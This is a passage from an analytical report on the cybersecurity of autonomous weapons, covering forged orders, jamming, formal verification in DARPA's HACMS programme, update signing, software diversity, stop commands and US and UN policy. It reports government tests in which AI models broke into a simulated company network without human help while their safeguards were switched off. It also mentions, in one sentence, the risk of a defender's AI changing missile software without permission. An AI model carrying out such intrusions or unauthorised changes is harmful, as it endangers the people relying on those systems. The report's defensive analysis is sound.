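| Ukrainian cable drones, 10 km spools | up to 50% | Militarnyi |
| Russian cable drones, up to 20 km | 80% | Militarnyi |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because reaching a target is not the same as hitting it and the distances differ. But Babenko estimates that at least 70% of the Ukrainian drones failed at the longer distance even though nobody was jamming their cables, so much of what goes wrong on a drone mission evidently has other causes. If the Russian figure is right, a well-made cable drone with a trained pilot can do as well as a drone with automatic guidance.

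### Proving that an order is genuine

Nearly all the Ukrainian evidence is about jamming. None of these accounts describes an enemy taking over an attack drone with forged orders, so the claim that autonomy protects against false orders rests on reasoning. A force can also defeat most forgeries without making its weapons autonomous.

The usual defense against false orders is authentication. The ground station and the weapon share a secret number, called a key. The station combines the key with each order to calculate a short code, which it sends with the order. The weapon does the same calculation and ignores the order if the codes differ. An enemy without the key has to guess the code. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possibilities, so an enemy who could try a million a second would probably need hundreds of thousands of years.

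An enemy could still record a genuine order and send it again later. To prevent this, the station gives each order a higher number than the last, and the weapon rejects any number it has already seen, so a recorded order to attack a bridge would not work a second time.

An enemy who captures a weapon might extract its key. If every weapon had the same key, as Unitree's robots did, the enemy could then command all of them. The owner can avoid this by giving each weapon a different key or by using digital signatures. With digital signatures, the weapon holds only a key for checking orders, which an enemy can't use to sign false ones. VGI-9 uses a simpler safeguard against the use of captured drones, requiring the pilot to enter a PIN before each mission to switch on the targeting function.

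Authentication does nothing against jamming, since a weapon can't check an order it never receives. It also fails if the enemy has broken into the ground station or can exploit a flaw in the code that reads incoming messages. A weapon with no receiver has no such code to exploit, which is the best remaining argument for cutting the link as a defence against false orders. But if the enemy can't break into a ground station or find such a flaw, giving false orders to a weapon with a well-designed authenticated link is about as hard as giving them to a weapon with no link.

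### Should a weapon refuse orders?

An order can pass authentication and still come from an enemy, so the weapon's software could also check the order's content. Suppose a drone is launched to attack tanks inside a square 10 kilometres wide during the next two hours. If it receives an order to attack a building outside the square, it could reject the order. Scharre points out that soldiers can refuse a senseless order, and this check would give the drone a limited form of that ability.

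Built-in limits on what a weapon may attack, such as a rule against attacking its own side's base, help most against an enemy who wants to turn the weapon on that side. They don't stop a false order that falls within the limits, and an enemy could defeat them with false satellite signals or a tampered software update.

A more ambitious check would block unusual orders, but most of the orders it blocked would be genuine. Suppose 1 order in 10,000 is false, and the check blocks 90% of false orders and 1% of genuine ones. For every 10,000 orders, it would block about 100 genuine ones and an average of 0.9 false ones. Commanders under pressure would soon switch it off. Fixed limits cause less trouble because commanders know them in advance.

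Allowing a weapon to refuse orders also creates risks. The Defense Science Board notes that designers might let a machine take control from its human supervisor when it receives contradictory instructions. An enemy who sent false orders contradicting the real ones could then cause the weapon to ignore its owner's orders too.

A better rule might be for the weapon to accept orders to stop or return home but never a new target in flight. A forged order could then disable the weapon, which an enemy might have managed by other means, but could not redirect it. The owner could still call off an attack but could no longer send the weapon to a more important target.

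### What the owner loses without a link

The link that might carry a false order also carries the order to stop and the first signs that something is wrong, such as a picture of the wrong vehicle or an implausible position. Vignard asks how operators out of contact with a weapon would know that an enemy had compromised it. The Defense Science Board recommends that autonomous systems monitor themselves for spoofing and intrusion and alert the operator, but a weapon can't send that alert without a link.

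Supervising drones takes much less bandwidth than piloting them. DARPA's CODE programme developed software for groups of drones operating where jamming makes remote control impossible, but its designers still planned for a link of no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a commander. Scharre told Atherton that this could carry a snapshot of a possible target about every other second. Each picture would be small and blurry, at about 12 kilobytes, but might be enough to tell a tank from a bus.

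A slower link is also harder to jam. If live video takes 5 million bits per second and the snapshots take 50,000, a transmitter of the same power can put 100 times as much energy into each snapshot bit, so the receiver can tolerate roughly 100 times as much noise. Because a signal weakens with the square of the distance, a jammer would have to come about ten times closer to have the same effect. An order to stop can be even shorter, a few hundred bits repeated over several seconds. The weapon could also receive orders without transmitting anything. This would hide its position and still let operators recall it, but they would have no pictures to help them decide when to do so.

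A link can be worth keeping even if an enemy sometimes exploits it, depending on how often each kind of failure happens. As an invented example, suppose a weapon goes badly wrong for reasons unrelated to the link in 1 mission out of 1,000, and a supervisor notices in time to recall it over the link in half of those cases. Suppose an enemy also takes over the weapon through the link in 1 mission out of 10,000. Over 10,000 missions, the link would prevent five disasters and cause one. If jamming blocked 80% of recalls, the link would prevent only one disaster and would no longer make the weapon safer.

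The calculation overstates the value of the link because it assumes that jamming and other failures happen independently. An enemy who had deceived a group of drones would probably jam the recall order at the same moment. Recall is therefore more useful against accidents than against a well-planned attack. A sudden loss of contact with many drones would at least warn the owner not to launch more.

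Designers must also decide what the weapon does when the link fails. If it attacks only while it has contact, an enemy can disable it by jamming. If it carries on without contact, jamming no longer stops the mission, but the weapon operates unsupervised until the link returns. Hall observes that a system's degree of autonomy may change as it goes in and out of contact with its operators.

### Four designs against six threats

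The table compares two piloted weapons with two autonomous ones. It assumes that the supervised weapon has an authenticated link and carries on if it loses contact, and that the piloted weapons have no automatic final guidance.

| Threat | Remote control, unprotected link | Remote control, authenticated link | Supervised autonomy | Autonomy without a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming of the link | Usually ends the mission | Usually ends the mission | Mission continues without supervision | No effect |
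| Forged orders | Can take over the weapon | Fail unless the enemy has the key or the ground station | Fail unless the enemy has the key or the ground station | Impossible in flight, possible before launch |
| False navigation signals | Pilot may notice on the video | Pilot may notice on the video | Weapon may go astray, supervisor may notice | Weapon may go astray unnoticed |
| Deceived sensors | Pilot may see through the trick | Pilot may see through the trick | Supervisor may stop the attack | Nobody can stop the attack |
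| Tampered updates | Pilot may notice odd behaviour | Pilot may notice odd behaviour | Can change the choice of target, supervisor may notice | Can change the choice of target unnoticed |
| Inability to recall | Only if the link fails, and the weapon then usually crashes | Only if the link fails, and the weapon then usually crashes | Whenever the link fails, while the weapon can still attack | Always |

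It is very uncertain how often a supervisor would notice deception or tampering. The American tests and the Patriot shootdowns showed that people often miss an intrusion or trust a wrong label, and a supervisor watching 50 drones would miss more than a pilot watching one. If supervisors rarely noticed either, the two autonomous designs would be almost equally exposed to both, and the case for keeping the link would be weaker.

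Autonomy without a communications link has a clear advantage only against jamming and forged orders. Authentication removes most of the advantage against forged orders, and a control cable removes nearly all of both advantages within its range. Drones like the Lupynis, which a pilot steers until the last few hundred metres, get much of the protection against jamming and are beyond recall for only a few seconds. The military case for more autonomy is strongest for long flights through heavy jamming to find moving targets, where a cable is too short and a pilot can't see the target in time to choose it.

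Where a weapon is used matters as much as its design. A drone hunting convoys deep in enemy territory is likely to face jamming and unlikely to encounter its own side's troops, so its owner may reasonably value resistance to jamming above the ability to recall it, although civilians on the same roads would bear much of the risk. When armed drones patrol a disputed island in peacetime, one wrong attack could start a war, and a drone that returns to base when jammed does far less harm than one that nobody can recall.

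## Which defences limit the harm from one flaw?

A rule that sends a jammed drone home limits the harm from only one kind of attack. A force can also try to remove flaws before an enemy finds them, keep one flaw from affecting every weapon, and limit the damage a weapon can do if something goes wrong.

### Proving that software lacks certain flaws

Testing shows only that a program handled the inputs the testers tried. Suppose a drone sets aside 100 bytes of memory for each incoming message but never checks the message's length. A longer message would overwrite the memory next to those 100 bytes, and an attacker might use this to run code on the drone. Testers could send a million messages without sending one that is too long. A mathematical proof can establish that no message will write past the 100 bytes, and a computer can check each step of the proof.

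From 2012 to 2017, DARPA tried this on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that hostile testers first had six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The testers compromised it within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), written by the engineers who then rebuilt both aircraft's software.

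For the quadcopter, the engineers wrote about 80,000 lines of new code in the first phase and proved three things about it. The software was "memory safe", which rules out errors like the overlong message. It would drop any message that was malformed or not authenticated. Any genuine message that reached the quadcopter would eventually reach the motor controller. The testers then had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in by radio. In 2021 DARPA invited everyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to try, and nobody succeeded, its programme manager told Air Force Magazine. (That adds only a little, since a convention is short.)

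The engineers rebuilt most, but not all, of the helicopter's software. They proved that two parts of the code are correct: the part that detects when the helicopter is on the ground and a "geofence", which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. In flight demonstrations, neither an infected device in a USB socket nor a camera preloaded with malicious code could make the helicopter leave that area.

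These results are impressive, partly because the testers had more information than most enemies would. But a proof covers only the properties engineers have written down, and it is valid only if their assumptions hold. The HACMS engineers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that every order from an authorised user was legitimate, so someone with a stolen operator's identity could have given the aircraft any order. They also accepted that an enemy could always jam the radio.

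Draper Laboratory led the testing and, in *The Fracture Project* (2017), credited the programme with "revolutionary advances" but also reported vulnerabilities in the finished vehicles. One aircraft could violate its geofence because the written specification did not match what people wanted. A ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because its software poorly modelled how quickly it slowed down. Flaws also remained in communications security, much of which the programme had left out of its scope. Cofer and colleagues write that the testers found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of the two aircraft. This may be true of coding errors, but it sounds too generous if the geofence was one of those parts.

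Formal proof is the most direct defence against shared software flaws because it removes a whole class of them from every copy at once. However, a mistake in the specification also goes into every copy, and the proof may make people less likely to look for it.

Proofs also leave a gap in the software that an autonomous weapon uses to recognise targets. The quadcopter's camera software, which picked out objects of a chosen colour, was one of the parts the engineers left unproved. A trained model that recognises tanks would be even harder to prove correct, since nobody can define exactly how a tank looks in every possible image. Engineers could prove that the model's output never corrupts memory, but not that the model identifies tanks correctly.

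Proofs also took a lot of work. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that HACMS used, has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its makers spent two person-years designing and writing it and 11 proving it correct. These figures predate AI systems that can write proofs, so the work required is probably much less now. In June 2025 the US Air Force said it would use such tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, the projects in that programme last about two years each and are meant to measure the cost, time and expertise required.

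### Signed and staged updates

Proved code is no protection if an intruder can replace it. Developers can guard against this by signing each update, which means using a secret key to calculate a signature from the new software. Each weapon checks the signature before installing the update, and the check fails if even one character has changed. An intruder who controls only the update server can then hold updates back but can't alter them. The weapon should also refuse any version older than its own, because an enemy could otherwise send it a genuine old version with a known flaw.

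Signing does not help if the intruder steals the key or adds malicious code before the developer signs. A force can make these attacks harder by requiring a second signature from a separate test office that builds the software from the source code on its own computers. The intruder would then have to break into both the developer and the test office, or hide the change well enough that the test office signs it too.

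A staged update goes to a small group of weapons first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This works well against obvious faults. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to a few thousand computers in July 2024 and waited an hour, it would probably have seen them crash and stopped the update before it reached millions of others.

Detecting less obvious faults requires trying an update on a larger first group of weapons. Suppose a bad update gives each weapon a 5% chance of failing per day. If ten weapons run it for three days, there is about a 21% chance that none will fail (0.95³⁰). With 50 weapons, the chance falls to about 0.05%.

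Staging updates is much weaker against an enemy, who can write code that does nothing until the whole fleet has installed it. Staging also delays repairs. With four stages and a three-day wait after each of the first three, the last weapons get a fix nine days after the first. A force would want a faster route for emergencies, but an intruder could try to use that route to spread a malicious update.

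### Separate keys and isolated parts

Giving each weapon its own key for authenticating orders limits the harm from a captured weapon, because the owner can cancel that weapon's key without changing any other weapon's key. This protection fails if an intruder can copy every key from a single file at the ground station, or if the code that checks the keys has a flaw.

Isolation keeps a flaw in one part of a weapon from affecting the rest. In the second phase of HACMS, the engineers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, one for the proved security and communications code and one for an ordinary Linux system with the camera software. They gave the testers full control of the Linux compartment, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. The testers destroyed the camera software during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. In six weeks, the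 testers never got out of the compartment.

This method lets a force keep old software that would be too expensive to prove correct. In 2025 a team ran unmodified software inside an isolated compartment for a surveillance mission by several autonomous drones, according to a presentation from seL4. The test used real computing hardware but simulated the flight.

An autonomous weapon could run its recognition model in one compartment and keep the limits on where and when to attack in another. An attacker who took over the model could make it label a bus as a tank, but couldn't extend the search area to the next town. The same attack would still work on every copy of the weapon.

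### Four software families instead of one

A force could instead deliberately run different software on different weapons. Suppose its 1,000 weapons all run the same software, and there is a 10% chance that the enemy has a working exploit for it. The force then has a 10% chance of losing all 1,000 weapons.

Suppose a military divides its autonomous weapons equally among four families, each with separately written software. If the enemy has a 10% chance of having an exploit for each family and these chances are independent, the probability of losing all four families is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. But the probability of losing at least one family is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

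In the last column of the table, the four families are less independent because they share a component, such as a radio module, with an assumed 2% chance of an exploit. Each family's total risk is still 10%.

| | One family | Four independent families | Four families with a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing all 1,000 weapons | 10% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 10% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
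| Chance of losing any | 10% | 34% | 30% |
| Average loss | 100 weapons | 100 weapons | 100 weapons |

Variety makes a total loss less likely and a partial loss more likely, without reducing the average loss. This helps if the force needs most of its weapons to stop an invasion, because it can fight on with 750 but not with none. But variety is a bad choice if a single wrong attack could start a war. For the armed drones over a disputed island, four families would more than triple the chance that an enemy could make at least one drone fire.

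The shared component makes a total loss 200 times as likely as with fully independent families. A force that buys four sets of software but the same radio module for all of them therefore gives up most of the protection against that outcome.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The arithmetic assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program used simulated radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

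Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students made some of the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved at least two programs, and the programs that failed together came from both universities. Separating the programmers did not prevent shared mistakes, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

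The same figures show that variety still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. Joint failure was therefore about 54 times rarer than failure of a single program. It would have been about 1,900 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Theirs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and the programmers were students, though some had worked professionally. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied that some critics had misdescribed it (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could show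 that programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

The experiment also measured accidental failures, not attacks. An exploit often depends on exact details of the code. Separately written programs are less likely to share those details than to share a misunderstanding of geometry, so variety might work better against exploits than against accidental errors. It would probably work less well against adversarial inputs, since models trained on similar images tend to make similar errors.

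### What variety costs

Writing four versions of a program costs about four times as much as writing one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this expense limited N-version programming mainly to safety-critical systems, but people are experimenting with it again because language models have made code so cheap. If the same language model writes all four versions, though, it might repeat a mistake in each.

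Software must be maintained long after it is written. A force with four families must test four sets of fixes, and if it has only one test team, the last family may wait four times as long as the first. During that wait, an enemy can use flaws that the force already knows about. Splitting the same security staff among four families could also raise each one's risk above 10%.

Weapons that fight together must exchange messages in a common format, so the different families again have something in common. The Little Bird uses a NATO standard that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. This is convenient for allies, but a flaw in the standard could affect every drone that follows it.

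A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 promotes software reuse across the department, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The instruction also treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Reuse makes sense if the shared code is small and proved correct, like seL4, but it's much riskier for a large program that nobody has examined closely.

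A force may get some variety in its weapons without planning it. Ukraine buys drones from many companies, so one exploit is unlikely to work on every drone unless it targets a module or guidance system that many of the drones use.

### Limits on ammunition, time and area

None of these measures guarantees that a weapon will never be compromised, so a force can also limit what a compromised weapon can do. The most dependable limits are physical, because an intruder cannot add missiles or fuel to a drone in flight. Loading two missiles instead of six onto each of 100 drones would cap the number of wrong attacks at 200 instead of 600, but the drones would have to return for ammunition three times as often.

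A time limit is nearly as good if it runs on a separate circuit that cuts power to the weapons after, say, 30 minutes. If the limit exists only in the main software, an attacker who can change the attack rule can probably change the limit too.

An area limit is more fragile because false satellite signals can shift it, and even a carefully built limit can contain a mistake, as the geofence violation in HACMS shows. Designers can reduce the risk from false signals by making the weapon hold fire when its camera and satellite receiver give different positions. An enemy could then use false signals to stop the weapon from attacking, but could not so easily redirect it.

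Human approval, which Scharre calls "a natural fail-safe", also limits harm, because even a careless operator slows the attacks. If one person takes 30 seconds to approve each attack, the fleet can make at most 120 attacks an hour, so it would need five hours to fire 600 missiles. That might give someone else time to notice.

The approval step needs the same separation as the timer, because otherwise one exploit could remove it from every weapon. If a separate circuit blocked the weapon from firing without a signed approval, an attacker would have to defeat two systems.

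### When the stop command is the flaw

A universal stop command tells every weapon in a fleet to stop attacking. It is a safeguard against mass failure, but it can also become a flaw that every weapon shares. The fleet's owner wants the command to work from many places, in an emergency, and on weapons whose other software has failed, all of which favour a simple command with few checks. An enemy who learned how to send it could disarm the fleet at the start of an invasion.

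The original HACMS quadcopter had a similar weakness. Fisher and colleagues suspect that its manufacturer cared more about ensuring someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out. That priority makes sense for a hobby drone, whose owner mostly worries about losing it.

A force can keep the stop command and make it less dangerous. It could divide 1,000 weapons into 20 groups, each with its own stop key, so that a stolen key would stop only 50. It could require two officers to sign any order that stops every group. It could also make the stop temporary, so that the weapons hold fire for 20 minutes and then wait for a new order. The owner would then lose the use of the weapons for 20 minutes after a forged command, instead of losing the fleet to a forged self-destruct command.

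These precautions make a real emergency stop slower. If collecting the second signature takes three minutes, a fleet making ten wrong attacks a minute will make 30 more. One compromise is to let a single officer stop one group immediately but require two officers to stop the whole fleet.

The stop command should also run on code separate from the software it is meant to stop, or the flaw that makes the weapons malfunction may also disable the command. If that separate code is identical in every weapon, it needs at least as much scrutiny as anything else on board. It is small enough to be a good candidate for a mathematical proof that it works correctly.

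### AI systems that find flaws

The machines in DARPA's 2016 contest found and repaired flaws in software prepared for it. AI systems can now break into realistic networks. The best recent evidence comes from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the British government's AI Security Institute describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had reviewed the network's security design and had not deliberately planted a way in, according to the abstract of its paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

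GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Progress has been fast. No model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

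The Zero Energy result applies most directly to the ordinary computers around a weapon. Command networks, developers' offices and update servers resemble a company network, and an intruder in any of them may be able to reach many weapons. The result is weaker evidence about the software on the weapon itself, which often runs on unusual hardware, has no internet connection, and is hard to practise attacking without a copy. But an enemy who has captured a drone has a copy, and the Molniya's makers had not encrypted its software.

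AI also weakens the protection that software variety offers. If developing an exploit costs $2 million, attacking four software families costs about $8 million, and an enemy may attack only one. If AI cuts the cost to $50,000 per exploit, the enemy can attack all four for $200,000.

Owners have a large advantage because they can search their own source code for flaws before the weapon leaves the factory. Civilian developers are already repairing flaws quickly. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), pointed out that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

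His colleague Dave Chismon still expects AI to favour attackers, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). This seems especially likely for weapons, because an attacker's AI can fail and try again, while a defender's AI that changes a missile's software without permission could cause an accident.

In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new. This is a concern for weapons like those in GAO's review, some of which had default passwords or flaws that earlier testers had already reported.

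### The race to repair

When both sides can find flaws quickly, the time it takes to install a repair matters more. Suppose a weapon's owner discovers a flaw and needs six months to fix it across the fleet. If an enemy would take an average of 24 months to find the same flaw, and has the same chance of finding it each month, the chance that the enemy finds it before the owner finishes the repair is about 22%. If AI shortens the enemy's average to three months, the chance rises to about 86%. To bring the chance back to 22%, the owner would have to finish the repair in about three weeks.

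These numbers are invented, but one American weapons programme did have a three-week deadline for installing fixes, and its staff told GAO that full testing could take months. AI can speed up finding a flaw and writing a repair much more easily than it can speed up a flight test or the return of a missile from a ship.

Cofer and colleagues note that certification rules also make embedded software hard to patch. For some older equipment, nobody has the source code any more. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes tools DARPA has developed to make small repairs directly to the compiled program, but someone still has to test and install the result.

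Cheap drones may be easier to keep up to date than expensive missiles. A drone used within about a month of being built can carry the newest software without an update. A missile stored for ten years needs many updates to stay equally current, and if a force skips them, it may be relying on software whose flaws its enemy has had ten years to find.

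## What do military rules and treaty talks require?

A force's own rules partly determine whether it adopts any of these defences. The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not unarmed drones or systems that aren't weapons. Command software like the Army's NGC2 would therefore probably fall under other rules, although an intruder in that software might reach many weapons at once.

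### What Directive 3000.09 demands

Developers must match a weapon's security to the harm that could result from an unintended engagement or from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The 2012 version referred to "loss of control" to such parties. "Interfering" is broader and seems to include an enemy who misleads a weapon without taking it over. Weapons that use AI must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

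The directive's definition of "failure" includes coding errors, human mistakes and "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys". The duty to minimise failures therefore applies to nearly every way of attacking a weapon. But minimising them only means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

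Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Developers must repeat cyber tests, and after the first round of operational testing they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, which would shorten the time needed to repair a flaw.

Under the directive, a weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area its commanders intended must break off or request an operator's input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off. For a supervised weapon, a person must be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive also allows unsupervised autonomous weapons, and it doesn't explain how anyone would deactivate one that has no receiver, though a built-in timer might be enough.

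### Who has to approve a weapon

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive review in cases of urgent military need.

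Some supervised weapons don't need this review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exemption, even though Patriot accounts for the best-documented friendly-fire deaths. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing and cybersecurity requirements.

It is hard to judge how well the senior review works, because the public record doesn't show whether it has secretly stopped dangerous designs or rarely been used. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the risks and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. The group also cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official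 would not comment on individual weapons.

### The directive in 2026 and the new command

The 2023 directive appears to still be in force. GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of technical standards, listed it as the latest version in June 2026. A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the department's definitions needed an update, which suggests that the department had not yet made one. There has been no public sign of a replacement since.

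Pressure to move faster has grown, however. In June President Trump directed the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). His more recent guidance on counter-drone weapons is meant to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Some of those weapons would probably be exempt from the senior review anyway.

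On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It will have "service-like authorities", presumably some of the powers the Army and Navy have to develop and buy equipment. Hegseth also wants to move money and buying decisions closer to front-line units (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

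The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027, but its powers are not settled. A memo of 30 November requires the planners to discuss them with Congress by the end of December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress passes no law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

None of these reports names a new approver or tester for autonomous weapons. The current directive applies to the whole department, so the command would need the same senior approvals as everyone else. But the directive assigns weapon design and testing to the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, so the Pentagon would probably have to add the new command to that list. Because the directive is department policy and not law, the Pentagon's leaders could change who approves weapons without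 asking Congress.

Putting buyers and users in one command could speed up the slow feedback that Ding blames for accidents. But it would also give people under pressure to field drones quickly more say over whether the drones are ready. A much-reduced DOT&E would be the independent check on them.

### Britain and NATO

Britain and NATO have published broader principles on military AI. A 2022 British defence policy requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", with regular testing as they learn or move to new settings. It also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits allies to test the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life, and to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

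Both apply to military AI in general, from office software to missiles. They are easier to meet than the American directive because they leave most of the detail to later guidance or to each member state.

### Hacking in the UN treaty talks

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, other safeguards (including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing") and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. The principle isn't binding, and a government could follow it by considering the risks without acting on them.

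The members decided to create the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and it later began drafting elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. It addresses the danger indirectly, by prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A weapon that an enemy could easily take over might fail that test, but a government would have to interpret the test as covering hacking.

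Under the draft, states should maintain human control by limiting the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, as well as the duration, area and number of those attacks. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself, which would cover weapons without a control link. The draft calls for realistic simulations of how a weapon would behave in use, but it sets no failure rate and doesn't mention enemy interference.

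The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it the following week at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed human control and judgment, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. He did not mention cybersecurity, though the report may still contain a clause on it. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

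According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explained that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The American directive instead classifies weapons by their intended use. Suppose a drone has all the software it needs to choose targets, but a single setting makes it wait for a pilot's approval. The Pentagon could class it as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. Under a capability test, the drone might count as autonomous, which would make sense if a hacker could change the setting.

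### What happened in November

Before the review conference, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 governments that saw the group's work as a basis for negotiations. ICRC (2026) agreed in August and urged states to negotiate a binding agreement in 2027. It wanted to add a ban on weapons that target people directly and a stricter limit on which objects a weapon may attack, but neither addition concerns hacking. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the final report incomplete but a sufficient starting point.

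Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty and insisted that the report should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Turkey's reluctance to share code is understandable, but other governments could hardly check whether a weapon was secure without it. Britain and China wanted further work under a mandate that all members could accept.

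The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. The agreement contains no binding rules on security, reliability or human control, so national requirements will remain the ones that matter for at least two more years.

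### Legal reviews when the software keeps changing

A legal weapons review determines whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must carry one out. The United States and Turkey have not joined, but the Pentagon requires reviews under its own rules, including when it modifies a weapon.

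Legal reviewers can study a weapon's design, intended targets and test results, and ask how often it confuses a bus with a tank and whether anyone can stop it. But they can't examine a flaw nobody has found, and they usually can't trace why a trained model gives a particular answer. They also look mainly at the weapon's normal, expected use, because almost any weapon would be illegal if its owner had to consider every possible misuse. This makes a takeover by hackers hard to assess in a review.

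Software updates make the legal review harder to keep current. Suppose a drone's developers release a new version every two weeks and the review takes three months. When the reviewers finish, soldiers will be flying a version about six releases newer than the one reviewed. One solution is to approve a range of versions instead of a single one, for example any software that recognises only listed vehicles, passes a fixed test and stays within set limits. The developers then need a new review only when a version falls outside that range.

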